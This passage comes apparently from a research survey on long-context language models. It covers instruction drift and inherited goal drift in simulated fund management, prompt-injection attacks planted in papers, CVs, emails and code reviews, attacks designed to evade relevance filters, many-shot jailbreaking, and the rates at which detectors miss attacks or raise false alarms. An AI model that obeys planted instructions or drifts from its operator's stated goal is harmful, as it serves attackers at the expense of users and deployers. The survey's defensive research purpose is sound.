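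The test doesn't show how much of the failure is copying, and these conversations are short. Adding turns also may not always weaken the system prompt. When instructions conflicted, plain Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 15% of cases in a single exchange and 31% in longer conversations. For a version trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, the rate fell from 27% to 13%, and two small Qwen models also did slightly worse in longer conversations. The longer conversations probably include some in which only an earlier message contradicts the system prompt, which would make them easier.

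### Respect for the hierarchy did not predict resistance to drift

A model can also copy bad behaviour from another model's replies. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to favour companies with low emissions. The drift score was essentially the share of the money in the wrong kind of company.

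Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal under the pressure, while all the newer models kept to the goal almost exactly. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after its 30 steps, with its messages still in the input. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal under the same pressure on their own, now continued the drift. Reasoning models drifted less, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

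Several models that seemed to have drifted may have read an ambiguous instruction differently from its author rather than disobeyed it. The successor also took over GPT-4o-mini's investments, and in a related test, many models put new money into profitable companies but did not sell the old holdings. When the system prompt explicitly stated that the goal covered existing holdings, GPT-5-mini recovered fully, which it had not done under a vaguer prompt.

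A simple conflict test checked whether the models that resisted drift were also the most likely to put the system prompt above the user's instructions. The system prompt asked for profit, the user's first message asked for low emissions, and the model worked for ten steps with no other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it was among the models most prone to inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user, though both had resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in some other tests.

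Menon and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are largely unrelated. That is plausible, because the conflict test measures which of two people a model obeys, while the takeover test measures whether it continues a pattern. But the study compared only about eight model versions, and GPT-5.1 did best on both tests, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

The pattern can come from the model's own earlier actions. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the new goal at once. Inherited drift was much rarer in a second simulation, where models ordered patients in an emergency room, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

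### A conversation of 200 turns

In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) found no sign that long conversations make models worse at keeping to instructions, although they had expected this. They gave each model 12 facts and rules at the start, such as a project's code name or an order never to reveal a key. Every later message from the user contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or misleading text, and the model had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the 12 items. GPT-4o still had all 12 right after 142 turns, when the researchers stopped, and a DeepSeek model still did after 200. When the user tried to change the code name, GPT-4o pointed out the original one and asked for clarification.

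This is good evidence that noise alone need not erase an instruction. But the test is easy, because each question drew attention to the 12 items and GPT-4o often repeated them word for word, so the conversation in effect included a reminder at every turn. An assistant that must follow an instruction to name a clause, with no mention of it along the way, gets no such help. At 600 words a message, 200 turns would also come to at least 150,000 tokens, which is more than DeepSeek-V3.1's context window can hold. If the software dropped the oldest messages, the model may have been getting the facts from its own summaries.

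Another experiment by Ma and Liu found that models often ignore instructions even without a long conversation. When asked for a 1,000-word essay in a single short prompt, GPT-4o wrote 326 words, and when asked for at least eight items, it gave five. Researchers studying drift therefore need to test a short version of the same task for comparison, or they will blame length for failures that also occur in short prompts.

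### Does drift level off?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pushed for a more conversational style. In other tasks, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. At each turn, the researchers measured the divergence *D* between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, their standard for good behaviour.

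Divergence showed no steady growth over the eight turns of the rewriting task. To test for a force that pulls a model back, Dongre and colleagues fitted the equation

change in *D* = *a* + *bD*

If *b* is negative, a high divergence tends to fall at the next turn. The expected change is zero when the divergence equals −*a*/*b*. For Llama-3.1-8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which gives a stable level of 20.4.

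But a negative *b* is weak evidence of such a force. If *D* varies randomly around a fixed average *m*, with no connection between one turn and the next, the expected next value is always *m*. The expected change is then *m* − *D*, so *b* is −1. The three estimates without reminders lie between −0.96 and −1.43, close to what pure noise would produce. With reminders, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was −2.44. Taken literally, the equation would then multiply any distance from the stable level by −1.44 each turn, so the divergence would swing more and more widely.

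The measurements count against the idea that drift must escalate within a few turns, but they don't show that models keep following their instructions. A model that breaks the same rule at every turn has a stable divergence, and the two Llama models settled far from GPT-4.1. Eight turns are also too few to rule out a slow decline like the one Gamage measured over 25.

### Turns or tokens

A longer conversation has more turns and more tokens, and most of these studies increase both together:

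| Study | What grows | Are turns and tokens separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Gamage | Turns, with 10,000 extra tokens in some runs | Partly |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | Padding around one task | Yes, only tokens are varied |
| McMillan | The instruction file, and the code written | File length is separate, but code written and session tokens rise together |
| Menon and colleagues | Steps in a simulation | No |
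| Dongre and colleagues | Turns | No |
| Ma and Liu | Turns full of irrelevant text | No |

In some runs, Gamage gave the models descriptions of 20 additional tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, but kept the script the same. Across 4,004 trials, the number of tokens predicted rule violations, and including the number of turns did not improve the prediction.

Mistral Large 3, the model with the clearest drift, doesn't fit that result. It followed the ban on bullet points 53% of the time at turn 10 and 20% at turn 25, with or without the extra tokens. Something about the additional turns caused the drop in this model, and an obvious possible cause is the growing number of its own bulleted replies.

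The content of the added text also mattered. Descriptions of cloud-computing tools raised the share of reports with a broken rule by an average of 13 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 in Llama 3.3 70B. When Gamage substituted slightly longer descriptions of bland monitoring tools, 38% of the effect remained in Gemini and none in Llama. Both effects are small, but they are consistent with the retrieval experiments, where the content of added text usually mattered more than its amount.

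### Repeating and moving instructions

The obvious remedy for a forgotten instruction is to repeat it. Gamage recommends doing so before the turn at which a model usually starts to fail, and says this restores compliance, but reports no test of it. When Dongre and colleagues reminded the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7, divergence from GPT-4.1 fell by 6% to 12%, and an AI judge's ratings rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. In the rewriting task, the estimated stable level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Reminders seem to help modestly, though the evidence comes from a few old models and short conversations. Repeating a rule also makes it less likely to disappear when software summarises the session.

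Moving an instruction has helped less consistently. Putting the task after the padding helped in the AgentHarm tests, where it put the request right before the point where the model acts. McMillan detected no benefit from any position within the instruction file. Liu and colleagues moved the system prompt to the end of the input. They measured each party's influence by removing its text and seeing how much the model's probabilities for the first word changed. In the failed cases, the user still had more influence than the system prompt. They did not report whether obedience improved, but the result suggests that distance wasn't the main reason the system prompt had less influence.

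Stating the hierarchy more forcefully can reduce obedience to it. Liu and colleagues added a notice that the system prompt has absolute authority and that users can never override it. In longer conversations with conflicting instructions, obedience rose from 23% to 30% in Qwen3-4B and from 26% to 28% in Qwen3-8B, but fell from 31% to 13% in Llama-3.1-8B. Their method, IHDec, estimates at each token whether a lower-ranking party has more influence than a higher-ranking one, and adjusts the probabilities if so. It raised Llama's score to 51%, but roughly doubled the time per token in tests on Qwen models. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so companies that rent a model over the internet cannot use it.

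If the model is copying its own mistakes, removing them from the conversation history should help. The replacement test suggests either correcting a bad reply before the next turn or starting a new conversation with the rule but without the old replies, though none of these teams tried either in a working system. For a rule as simple as naming the clause, a program can check each answer and send back any that lacks a clause number, so that the model has no omission to copy in its next answer.

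## Security tests of injected instructions in long inputs

If a long input can make a model less likely to follow a developer's rule, it might also make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction. In the hotel case, the line asking for card details is one sentence in an email among 299 other documents, and the model might overlook it in a larger folder.

Attention theory doesn't settle whether a longer input makes a model more or less likely to obey an injected instruction. Two teams tested this in 2026 by planting the same instructions in short and long versions of the same input. One team lengthened short passages to about 5,000 tokens, and the other compared a paper's abstract with the full paper. In both tests, models without a defence obeyed the planted instruction about as often in the long version as in the short one.

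### From the abstract to the full paper

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests injected instructions in four office tasks: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a CV, reviewing a change to a program, and summarising an email thread. The attacker wants the model to rate the paper highly, shortlist the candidate, approve the change, or include a link in the summary, and the attack succeeds if the model does so. Models sometimes do these things without an attack, for example by approving a program change on its merits, so the researchers also measured how often that happens.

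In the length test, only the harmless part of the paper changed. The model received the abstract, the abstract with two randomly chosen sections, or the full paper. The default attack was a message written as if from someone in authority, such as the conference organisers. The table shows how often it succeeded without a defence and with three of the six defences tested.

| Input | No defence | Task repeated after the text | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
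|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 90% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper, in the length test | 98% | 96% | 45% | 78% |
| Full paper, in the main results | 100% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

PromptLocate is a program that finds and deletes the planted passage after a detector raises an alarm. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to ignore instructions inside documents.

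The extra text did not protect the undefended model. The attack success rate rose from 92% to 98%, which could be chance with about 100 papers, but a substantial drop would have shown up. The two strongest defences got much worse, by far more than chance could explain. MetaSecAlign 8B still blocked nearly all attacks with two sections added, but most attacks succeeded with the full paper.

The table has two full-paper rows because the published figures conflict. All seven values in the length test's full-paper row equal the averages over all four tasks, although the row should cover only papers. The main results give separate figures for paper review, which show an even larger effect of length, from 13% to 56% for PromptLocate and from 0% to 100% for MetaSecAlign 8B.

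In the main results, Yupei Liu and colleagues also compare defences they say they tested on Llama-3.1-8B with undefended attack success rates from a different model, Qwen3-8B. This makes no difference for papers and CVs, since the attacks succeeded every time on both models without defences. But it exaggerates the benefit of MetaSecAlign 8B for emails, where the defence appears to cut the success rate from 97% to 40%, although Llama's undefended rate was only 70%.

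The researchers suggest two reasons why defences weaken. The longer text may dilute whatever signal a defence relies on, or the position of the planted instruction may matter. The default attack's success rates match those for instructions planted at the end of the document, so that seems to be the default position. If so, each added section also moved the planted instruction further from the developer's instruction at the start, and the test can't separate the effect of this distance from that of dilution.

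PromptLocate's detector flagged every contaminated paper, so the failures must have occurred in the next step, where the program picks the passage to delete. That step has more text to search in a full paper than in an abstract.

On three older benchmarks, with inputs of tens to a few hundred tokens, at most 1% of attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 8B. A company that chose the defence based on those scores would badly overestimate its protection for long documents. The results may not apply to the 70-billion-parameter version, which the study didn't include.

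### Short and long versions of 694 questions

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) started from 694 questions, each with a short encyclopedia passage. A language model added text on the same topic before and after the sentence containing the answer, without revealing the answer. The average passage grew to about 4,000 words, or 4,900 tokens. The planted instructions asked for something unrelated to the question and came in five styles, from a bare command to a gradual change of subject.

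The table shows the average success rate over the five styles, first with the short passages and then with the long ones.

| Defence | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% → 87% | 70% → 76% | 76% → 73% |
| Note telling the model not to follow instructions in the text | 90% → 85% | 43% → 81% | 71% → 71% |
| Warning about malicious content | 86% → 87% | 51% → 80% | 65% → 59% |
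| Question repeated after the text | 62% → 52% | 29% → 25% | 33% → 28% |
| RAGDefender, a filter that compares passages with each other | 83% → 87% | 52% → 81% | 69% → 66% |
| MINE, a filter that keeps text relevant to the question | 0.5% → 1.6% | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0.5% → 0.7% |

Without a defence, the averages moved by 5 points or less, some up and some down. The largest change for any single style was a 15-point rise in Llama-3.1-70B. This agrees with the result for scientific papers, although the models, tasks and most of the attacks were different.

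Phan and colleagues write that protective notes get diluted in longer passages. Their figures support this for only one of the three models, Llama-3.1-70B, where the note and the warning lost most of their protective effect. In the other two, the longer passage changed the success rate by less than 6 points, and in some cases the defence worked slightly better.

Repeating the question after the text worked better with long passages in all three models, plausibly because the repeated question is always right next to the answer, while much of the added text may fall between the planted instruction and the answer. But repeating the question had almost no effect in the paper-review test at any length. The technique may help against a crude command to change the subject but fail against instructions on how to do the model's assigned task.

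MINE splits the text into short spans and keeps those closest in meaning to the question and to each other. It doesn't look for attacks, but it removes a request for an advertisement from a passage about architecture because the request is off topic. This works as well in a long passage as in a short one.

### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker can get round a relevance filter by staying on topic. Phan and colleagues tested this with planted instructions written to blend in with the passage, one near each end, by an attacker who knew exactly how MINE works. Against Llama-3.1-70B, these attacks did better in the long passages whether the model had no defence, a note, the repeated question or MINE itself:

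| Defence | Short passages | Long passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% |
| Note telling the model not to follow instructions in the text | 61% | 98% |
| Question repeated after the text | 16% | 40% |
| MINE | 5% | 23% |

Two other defences, which try to detect and block the attack, did not get worse with length. They kept the attack's success rate at 17% or lower in both versions, but the model then answered at most 23% of the questions correctly, too few for the defences to be of much use.

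Part of MINE's decline may come from its settings. It keeps 5 spans of a short passage and 40 of a long one, so a disguised instruction has eight times as many places to fill. Keeping fewer spans would probably block more attacks but also lose more answers. The attacker also designed the disguise to beat MINE. The other rows therefore show how those defences handle a better disguise that wasn't tailored to them, and an attacker who targeted them might do better.

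Long context windows also make many-shot jailbreaking possible. In this attack, which Anthropic described in 2024, a user fills the window with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, to get the model to copy the pattern. The attack worked more often as the number of exchanges increased. Anthropic greatly reduced its success rate by screening and modifying prompts before they reached the model.

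### A planted line in the middle still works

Models often overlook evidence in the middle of a long input, which might suggest that a planted instruction is harmless there. LongPIBench shows otherwise. With Llama-3.1-8B and no defence, the attack succeeded this often in each position:

| Task | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
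| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

Injected instructions were least effective at the beginning of the input in three of the four tasks. With about 100 inputs per task, only the difference for code review is clearly too large to be chance. Instructions in the middle worked as well as those at the end.

Models may notice planted instructions even in the middle of a long input, where they usually miss more, because the instructions stand out. In the retrieval experiments, models missed evidence mainly when the surrounding text resembled it. Little in a scientific paper resembles an instruction to the reader, so ordinary paragraphs should draw little attention away from a planted one. If this is right, models might be less likely to notice a planted instruction in a folder of manuals, checklists and other legitimate instructions. Neither length test used such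 a folder.

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases a defence on this tendency to stand out. It tells a small model to obey any instruction it finds in the document, then checks which stretch of text receives the most attention as the model starts its reply. An injected instruction that draws more attention is therefore easier to find. If the attention is high enough, the program deletes the stretch and repeats the check, up to five times. The cleaned text then goes to the model that performs the user's task.

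The method held the success rate to 2% or less for seven models on six sets of tasks, with inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. It removed less than one token on average from clean inputs and took about 1.8 seconds per document. Several attacks designed to evade it succeeded at most 4% of the time. LongPIBench didn't include the method, so it is unclear how well the method would handle a long message from a supposed authority.

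### The task changes the result more than the model's age

Before cleaning the inputs, Geng and colleagues measured how often each model obeyed instructions planted at random places. The attacker wanted the model to begin its reply with a particular wrong answer.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a research paper | 92% | 21% | 13% |
| Answer questions from several documents | 66% | 6% | 1% |
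| Summarise a government report | 97% | 17% | 0% |
| Summarise several news articles | 91% | 3% | 1% |
| Write the next line of a program | 73% | 73% | 68% |
| Match a summary to one of 30 paragraphs | 27% | 1% | 0% |

GPT-5 resisted almost every attack in four of the tasks but obeyed the injected instructions two times out of three when completing a program. The inputs were all long, so length can't explain this gap. In the programming task, the model has to continue the text it has just read, which may make it harder to treat a planted line as data rather than an instruction.

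These tests did not test the same documents at different lengths. Geng and colleagues also report success rates of 59% to 99% on three sets of short inputs, but those inputs involve different tasks, so the results can't serve as a short-input baseline.

LongPIBench reports much worse results for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6. Averaged over the four tasks, the impersonation attack succeeded in 61% of cases, whereas the model produced the attacker's result in 8% of cases without any attack. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the figures were 98% and 10%. These results don't show that GPT-5.6 is easier to fool than GPT-5, because the attacks were very different and success can depend heavily on the attack. In the email task, for example, GPT-4.1 fell for the simpler attacks at most 2% of the time but for the impersonation attack 68% of the time.

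In the paper-review task, the impersonation attack adds false praise and invented honours to its instruction. A model may therefore raise its rating because it treats those claims as evidence, rather than because it follows the instruction. The author who planted the message gets the higher rating either way, but a defence that only stops a model from following injected instructions wouldn't stop false evidence from affecting the rating.

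Synthetic documents may exaggerate some of these rates. The researchers had GPT-5 write the main test documents, and all the attacks on the CVs it wrote succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 42% on real CVs. The success rate on real papers, emails and program changes was 100%, so the difference doesn't apply to every task.

How well a defence works varies just as much between tasks. In tests by Geng and colleagues, MetaSecAlign blocked every ordinary attack on government reports and news articles, although these were long inputs and more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against the undefended model. Its failure on full scientific papers therefore does not extend to all long documents. It let through 56% to 58% of ordinary attacks in the two question-answering tasks, and at least 85% of attacks in every task when a program had optimised them by trying many variations.

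PromptLocate let through at most 5% of the ordinary attacks in the same tests, a far smaller share than in LongPIBench. But it took about ten minutes per input, compared with ten seconds for an undefended model, and it lowered the quality of the answers even when there was no attack. The delay makes it impractical for a company that needs to answer employees' questions while they wait.

None of these figures shows how GPT-5.6 would have done with a shorter version of the same document. Tests of AI agents, which use tools and take actions as well as answer questions, rarely help measure the effect of length, because they usually present short tool results instead of full documents. A large public competition by Dziemian and colleagues (2026) covered agents that call tools, write programs or operate a computer, but a success rate from such a test shows the effect of length only if the same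 attack also appears in inputs of different sizes.

### Detectors that miss attacks or flag clean documents

Instead of relying on the model to ignore a planted instruction, a company can screen documents with a detector. Each detector can make two errors: it can flag a clean input, or it can miss a contaminated one. LongPIBench compared nine detectors on four tasks, and most made one of the two errors very often. Six examples, with the lowest and highest rate across the tasks:

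| Detector | Clean inputs flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0% | 100% |

Geng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own tests on real documents, where DataSentinel flagged every clean document and Prompt Guard missed between 50% and 99% of attacks. A detector that flags everything catches every attack, but it can't distinguish attacks from clean documents.

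Cutting a document into segments and checking each one makes an injected instruction easier to spot, because less text surrounds it. But Yupei Liu and colleagues found that smaller segments also produced more false alarms, and no segment size gave a good balance between detection and false alarms. If one flagged segment makes the whole input suspicious, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of segments, which explains much of the increase. With independent errors and a false-alarm rate of 1% per segment, a clean input of 50 segments triggers an alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99^50).

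Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured the effect with a detector called DeFuse. It looks for planted instructions that stay inactive until some later event. The detector scores overlapping windows of 15 words, moving five words at a time, and gives the document its highest window score. The researchers ran it on 500 clean email excerpts of each length with the same alarm threshold:

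| Words in the document | Windows | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% |

The false-alarm rate rises more slowly than it would if the windows' errors were independent. In that case, a 6.4% rate for two windows would imply about 3.3% for each window and 45% for 18. The measured rate for 18 windows was 30.6%, probably because neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words and so tend to be right or wrong together. Even so, the detector flagged everything at 2,000 words.

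The detector's ability to tell contaminated documents from clean ones barely declined. In the 2,000-word test, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any clean document would still have caught 97% of the contaminated ones. The failure came from using the same threshold at every length, and a developer could fix much of it by setting a stricter threshold for longer documents. But to catch every contaminated document, the detector would have had to flag 30% of the clean ones.

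Choosing the threshold is harder when documents vary in length. Szczepaniak and colleagues set a threshold that should have flagged 5% of clean emails. It flagged 46% of Wikipedia articles (median length about 1,000 words) and 84% of government reports (median 6,690 words). When they cropped every document to 100 words, a threshold set in the same way flagged at most 8.5% of any collection. Most of the difference therefore came from length rather than subject matter.

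Splitting the 300-document folder into 500-token segments would give the detector about 1,200 segments to check. If it wrongly flagged 1% of clean segments, at least one false alarm would be practically certain. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the folder at 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one clean segment in 23,000, again assuming independent errors. The company could delete flagged segments and keep the rest. At the 1% rate, this would remove about 12 clean segments, usually without harm, but one of them could contain clause 7.

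### More documents, more attempts

Even if longer inputs made each planted instruction less effective, they would tend to contain more of them. If a hypothetical 0.1% of documents are hostile, each independently of the others, an input of 10 documents has a 1% chance of containing at least one hostile document, and an input of 1,000 has a 63% chance.

A planted instruction does harm only if the assistant obeys it. If one document in 1,000 contains a planted instruction and each instruction works 90% of the time, the chance of a successful attack with 10 documents is 0.9%. To keep the risk that low with 1,000 documents, the success rate per instruction would have to fall to about 0.9%. A fall to 45%, a far larger drop than either length test found, would still leave a 36% chance of at least one success.

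Hostile documents probably don't occur independently. An outsider who can send one email can send twenty, and a shared drive that only staff can edit may contain none. When attacks cluster, fewer inputs contain any, but the affected ones contain several. Repeating an instruction helps the attacker, but less than it would if each copy worked independently. Geng and colleagues found that an instruction planted once in a long input succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B in 66% of cases, and the same instruction planted three times succeeded in 82%. At least one of three independent attempts would have succeeded in 96% of cases.

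The source of the added documents therefore matters as much as their number. Fifty emails from strangers can add far more exposure to injected instructions than a thousand policies that only the finance department can edit, which may add almost none.

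## Benchmark scores across model generations

Many of the experiments on distractors, conflicts and drift used small or old models, so newer models may no longer fail in these ways. On one benchmark, the best score by an OpenAI model at close to a million tokens rose from 37% to 96% between March and September 2026. But that benchmark measures how well a model finds one passage among similar ones, and missing a passage is only one of the five failures.

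### What the needle test shows

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, the tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. The tester then moves the needle and lengthens the text to get a score for each position and length. Chroma notes that near-perfect scores on this test have led many people to assume that models handle long inputs evenly.

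A model can pass the needle test by matching words, because the question usually repeats the needle's wording and nothing else in the text resembles it. Passing therefore shows little, though failing would be a bad sign. The equivalent for the hotel question would be a folder with one travel policy and 299 canteen menus.

Later tests are harder in different ways. The items below are simplified, except for NoLiMa's, which is an original.

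| Test | Sample item | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| RULER | The text sets A = 512. Many pages later it sets B = A, and later still C = B. Which variables equal 512? | Following a chain (other tasks use several needles or word counts) |
| NoLiMa | The text includes "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." Which character has been to Helsinki? | The question shares no key words with the evidence |
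| MRCR v2 | In a long conversation, the user asks eight times for a poem about tapirs. Reproduce the third poem. | Telling near-identical items apart by their order |
| GraphWalks | The text lists thousands of links between coded points. Which points are exactly two links away from point 4f9a? | Combining links from all over the input |
| Oolong | The text contains thousands of short messages. Are more of them spam or genuine? | Judging every item and adding up the results |

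These additions make the scores harder to interpret. Chroma points out that 72% of NoLiMa's items require outside knowledge, such as the fact that the Kiasma museum is in Helsinki, so a model may answer wrongly because it lacks that knowledge rather than because it failed to find the relevant text. Longer inputs also add links to follow in GraphWalks and messages to count in Oolong. MRCR v2 keeps the number of identical requests at eight, but longer conversations contain more requests that resemble them.

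### Successive models on MRCR v2

MRCR v2 offers the longest comparison across generations because OpenAI and Anthropic have both used it in their launch reports. A model gets partial credit when its text partly matches the correct text. A model that found all eight poems and picked one at random would be right an eighth of the time.

The GPT scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, *Introducing GPT-5.5* and launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The Claude scores come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 (its report on the new model's abilities and risks), as reproduced by allthings.how. All the scores are for the version with eight identical requests, and 256K means 262,144 tokens.

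| Model | 4K–8K | 128K–256K | 256K–512K | 512K–1M | Fall from first to last score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.3% | 29.6% | – | – | 35.7 points | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.2% | 77.0% | – | – | 21.2 points | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3% | 79.3% | 57.5% | 36.6% | 60.7 points | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% | 87.5% | 81.5% | 74.0% | 24.1 points | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 91.5% | 73.8% | 17.7 points | OpenAI |
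| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 100.0% | 96.3% | 3.7 points | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 91.9% | – | 78.3% | 13.6 points | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 59.2% | – | 32.2% | 27.0 points | Anthropic |

The drops in score cover different ranges of input length, so they are comparable only between models with the same columns filled in. The clearest comparison is between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. They score within a point of each other at 4K–8K, but GPT-5.5 scores twice as high at full length, so it handles long inputs better on this task.

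From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, by contrast, the score rose by 47 points at 128K–256K but also by 33 points at 4K–8K. Most of the long-context gain therefore came from getting better at the task itself, which GPT-5.1 often failed even in short conversations.

A small fall can also be misleading when the score is already low. GPT-5.1 dropped by 6 points between 64K–128K and 128K–256K, compared with 9 for GPT-5.2, but it started from only 36%. A steeper fall can reflect a higher starting score. GPT-5.6 Sol matched GPT-5.5 at full length but scored 10 points higher in the band before, so it fell further between the two.

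A model can also look better than it is when its scores are reported only for shorter contexts. *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives no scores beyond 256K, which made the model look almost unbeatable, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). GPT-5.4 scored about the same as GPT-5.2 up to 256K but lost more than half of its remaining score at longer lengths, and GPT-5.2 might well have done the same.

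Small score differences between lengths mean little, because the test uses different items at each length and so can't isolate the effect of length. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all scored 3 to 6 points lower at 8K–16K than at 16K–32K. Since all three models dipped there, the 8K–16K items are probably harder.

### How far to trust the Astra result

On these figures, GPT-6 Astra has almost solved MRCR v2. Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the continuing problems with long inputs. That could be right for retrieving one of several similar items, and any general claim that current models fail at half a million tokens is now out of date.

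However, OpenAI wrote the benchmark, published its data and ran the test on its own model. If a developer trained a model on similar exercises, the score would rise more than the model's ability to search a company's folder. OpenAI also reports the best result from any level of reasoning effort, but a customer may use a cheaper setting.

Reasoning effort may greatly affect scores. Claude Opus 4.7 was newer than Opus 4.6 and better at programming, but it scored 33 points lower at 256K. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, attributes this to the very large amount of reasoning that Opus 4.6 could do before answering, which Opus 4.7 did not support. If so, the two scores depend on how long the models reasoned as well as how well they read.

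Progress has been uneven in other model families. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M-Token Context* reports million-token scores of 18.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 65.1% for Sonnet 4.6. It lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 25.9%, only slightly above the 24.5% that *Long Context Benchmarks* lists for Gemini 3 Pro. CodingFleet lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 84.9% for 128K–256K, which would mean a drop of about 59 points, but CodingFleet's own table assigns the million-token score to another Gemini model. These second-hand figures are too unreliable for the main table.

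Anthropic has since phased out MRCR, arguing that it stacks up distractors to trick the model, which is not how people use long inputs. That objection is fair for eight poems about tapirs, but a shared drive with eight versions of a travel policy poses a fairly similar problem.

The long-context chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains only ProgramBench, a test in which the model gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden checks after one session and 93% after five, compared with 80% and 90% for Opus 4.8. Each session had a fresh budget of up to a million tokens. Anthropic considers this a strong measure of long-context programming, and it is closer to real work than tests of reproducing poems. But Anthropic doesn't break the scores down by input length, so we can't tell whether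 Opus 5's performance drops less than its predecessor's as the input grows, or whether better programming alone explains the gain.

### Following links is harder than finding a passage

The GraphWalks scores are lower. In the benchmark's "parents" task, the model must list every point that links directly to a given one. In the breadth-first search (BFS) task, it must follow links outward from a starting point for several steps. The F1 score penalises both missing and wrong points.

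| Model | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M | BFS, 256K | BFS, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 44.4% | 62.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1% | 58.5% | 73.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 72.0% | – | 41.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.6% | about 76% | 76.9% | 58.6% |

OpenAI ran the GPT tests. It also published most of the Claude scores, but did not state who ran those tests. The million-token scores for Opus 4.7 come from thezvi, who labels them 256K–1M, so the comparison with Opus 4.6 is approximate.

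GPT-5.5 scored 28 points lower at a million tokens than at 256K on the BFS task, and 32 points lower on the parents task. Some of that drop comes from the larger graph in the longer input. GPT-5.5 still did much better than the older GPT model at a million tokens, as it had before.

Claude Opus 4.7 did far worse than Opus 4.6 on MRCR v2 but better on both GraphWalks tasks, so a customer who relied on only one of these benchmarks could choose the wrong model for long inputs. OpenAI's launch post for Astra includes no GraphWalks score, so Astra's near-perfect retrieval may not extend to tasks like GraphWalks.

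Public leaderboards can hide differences in context length between scores, as LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* apparently does. It ranks Claude Mythos Preview first with 80.0%, ahead of Opus 4.6 with 61.5% and GPT-5.5 with 45.4%. But GPT-5.5's figure is its score at a million tokens, and OpenAI lists Opus 4.6 at 41.2% at that length.

Scores can depend more on the test than on the model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 scored 90.0% at 128K on BrowseComp Long Context, where the model answers questions from a long set of web search results. The same model scored 36.0% on MRCR v2 at 64K–128K.

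### Chroma's tests of July 2025

The 18 models Chroma tested included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. Chroma sells retrieval software, and two of the study's three authors are its chief executive and another cofounder. The company published its code so that others could repeat the tests.

Chroma's needle-similarity test used eight needles that answered the same question, some worded closely to it and some more loosely. The better models found even the loosely worded needles in short inputs. As the input grew, accuracy on those needles fell faster than on the close matches. Chroma attributes the fall to length, because the question and needle stayed the same.

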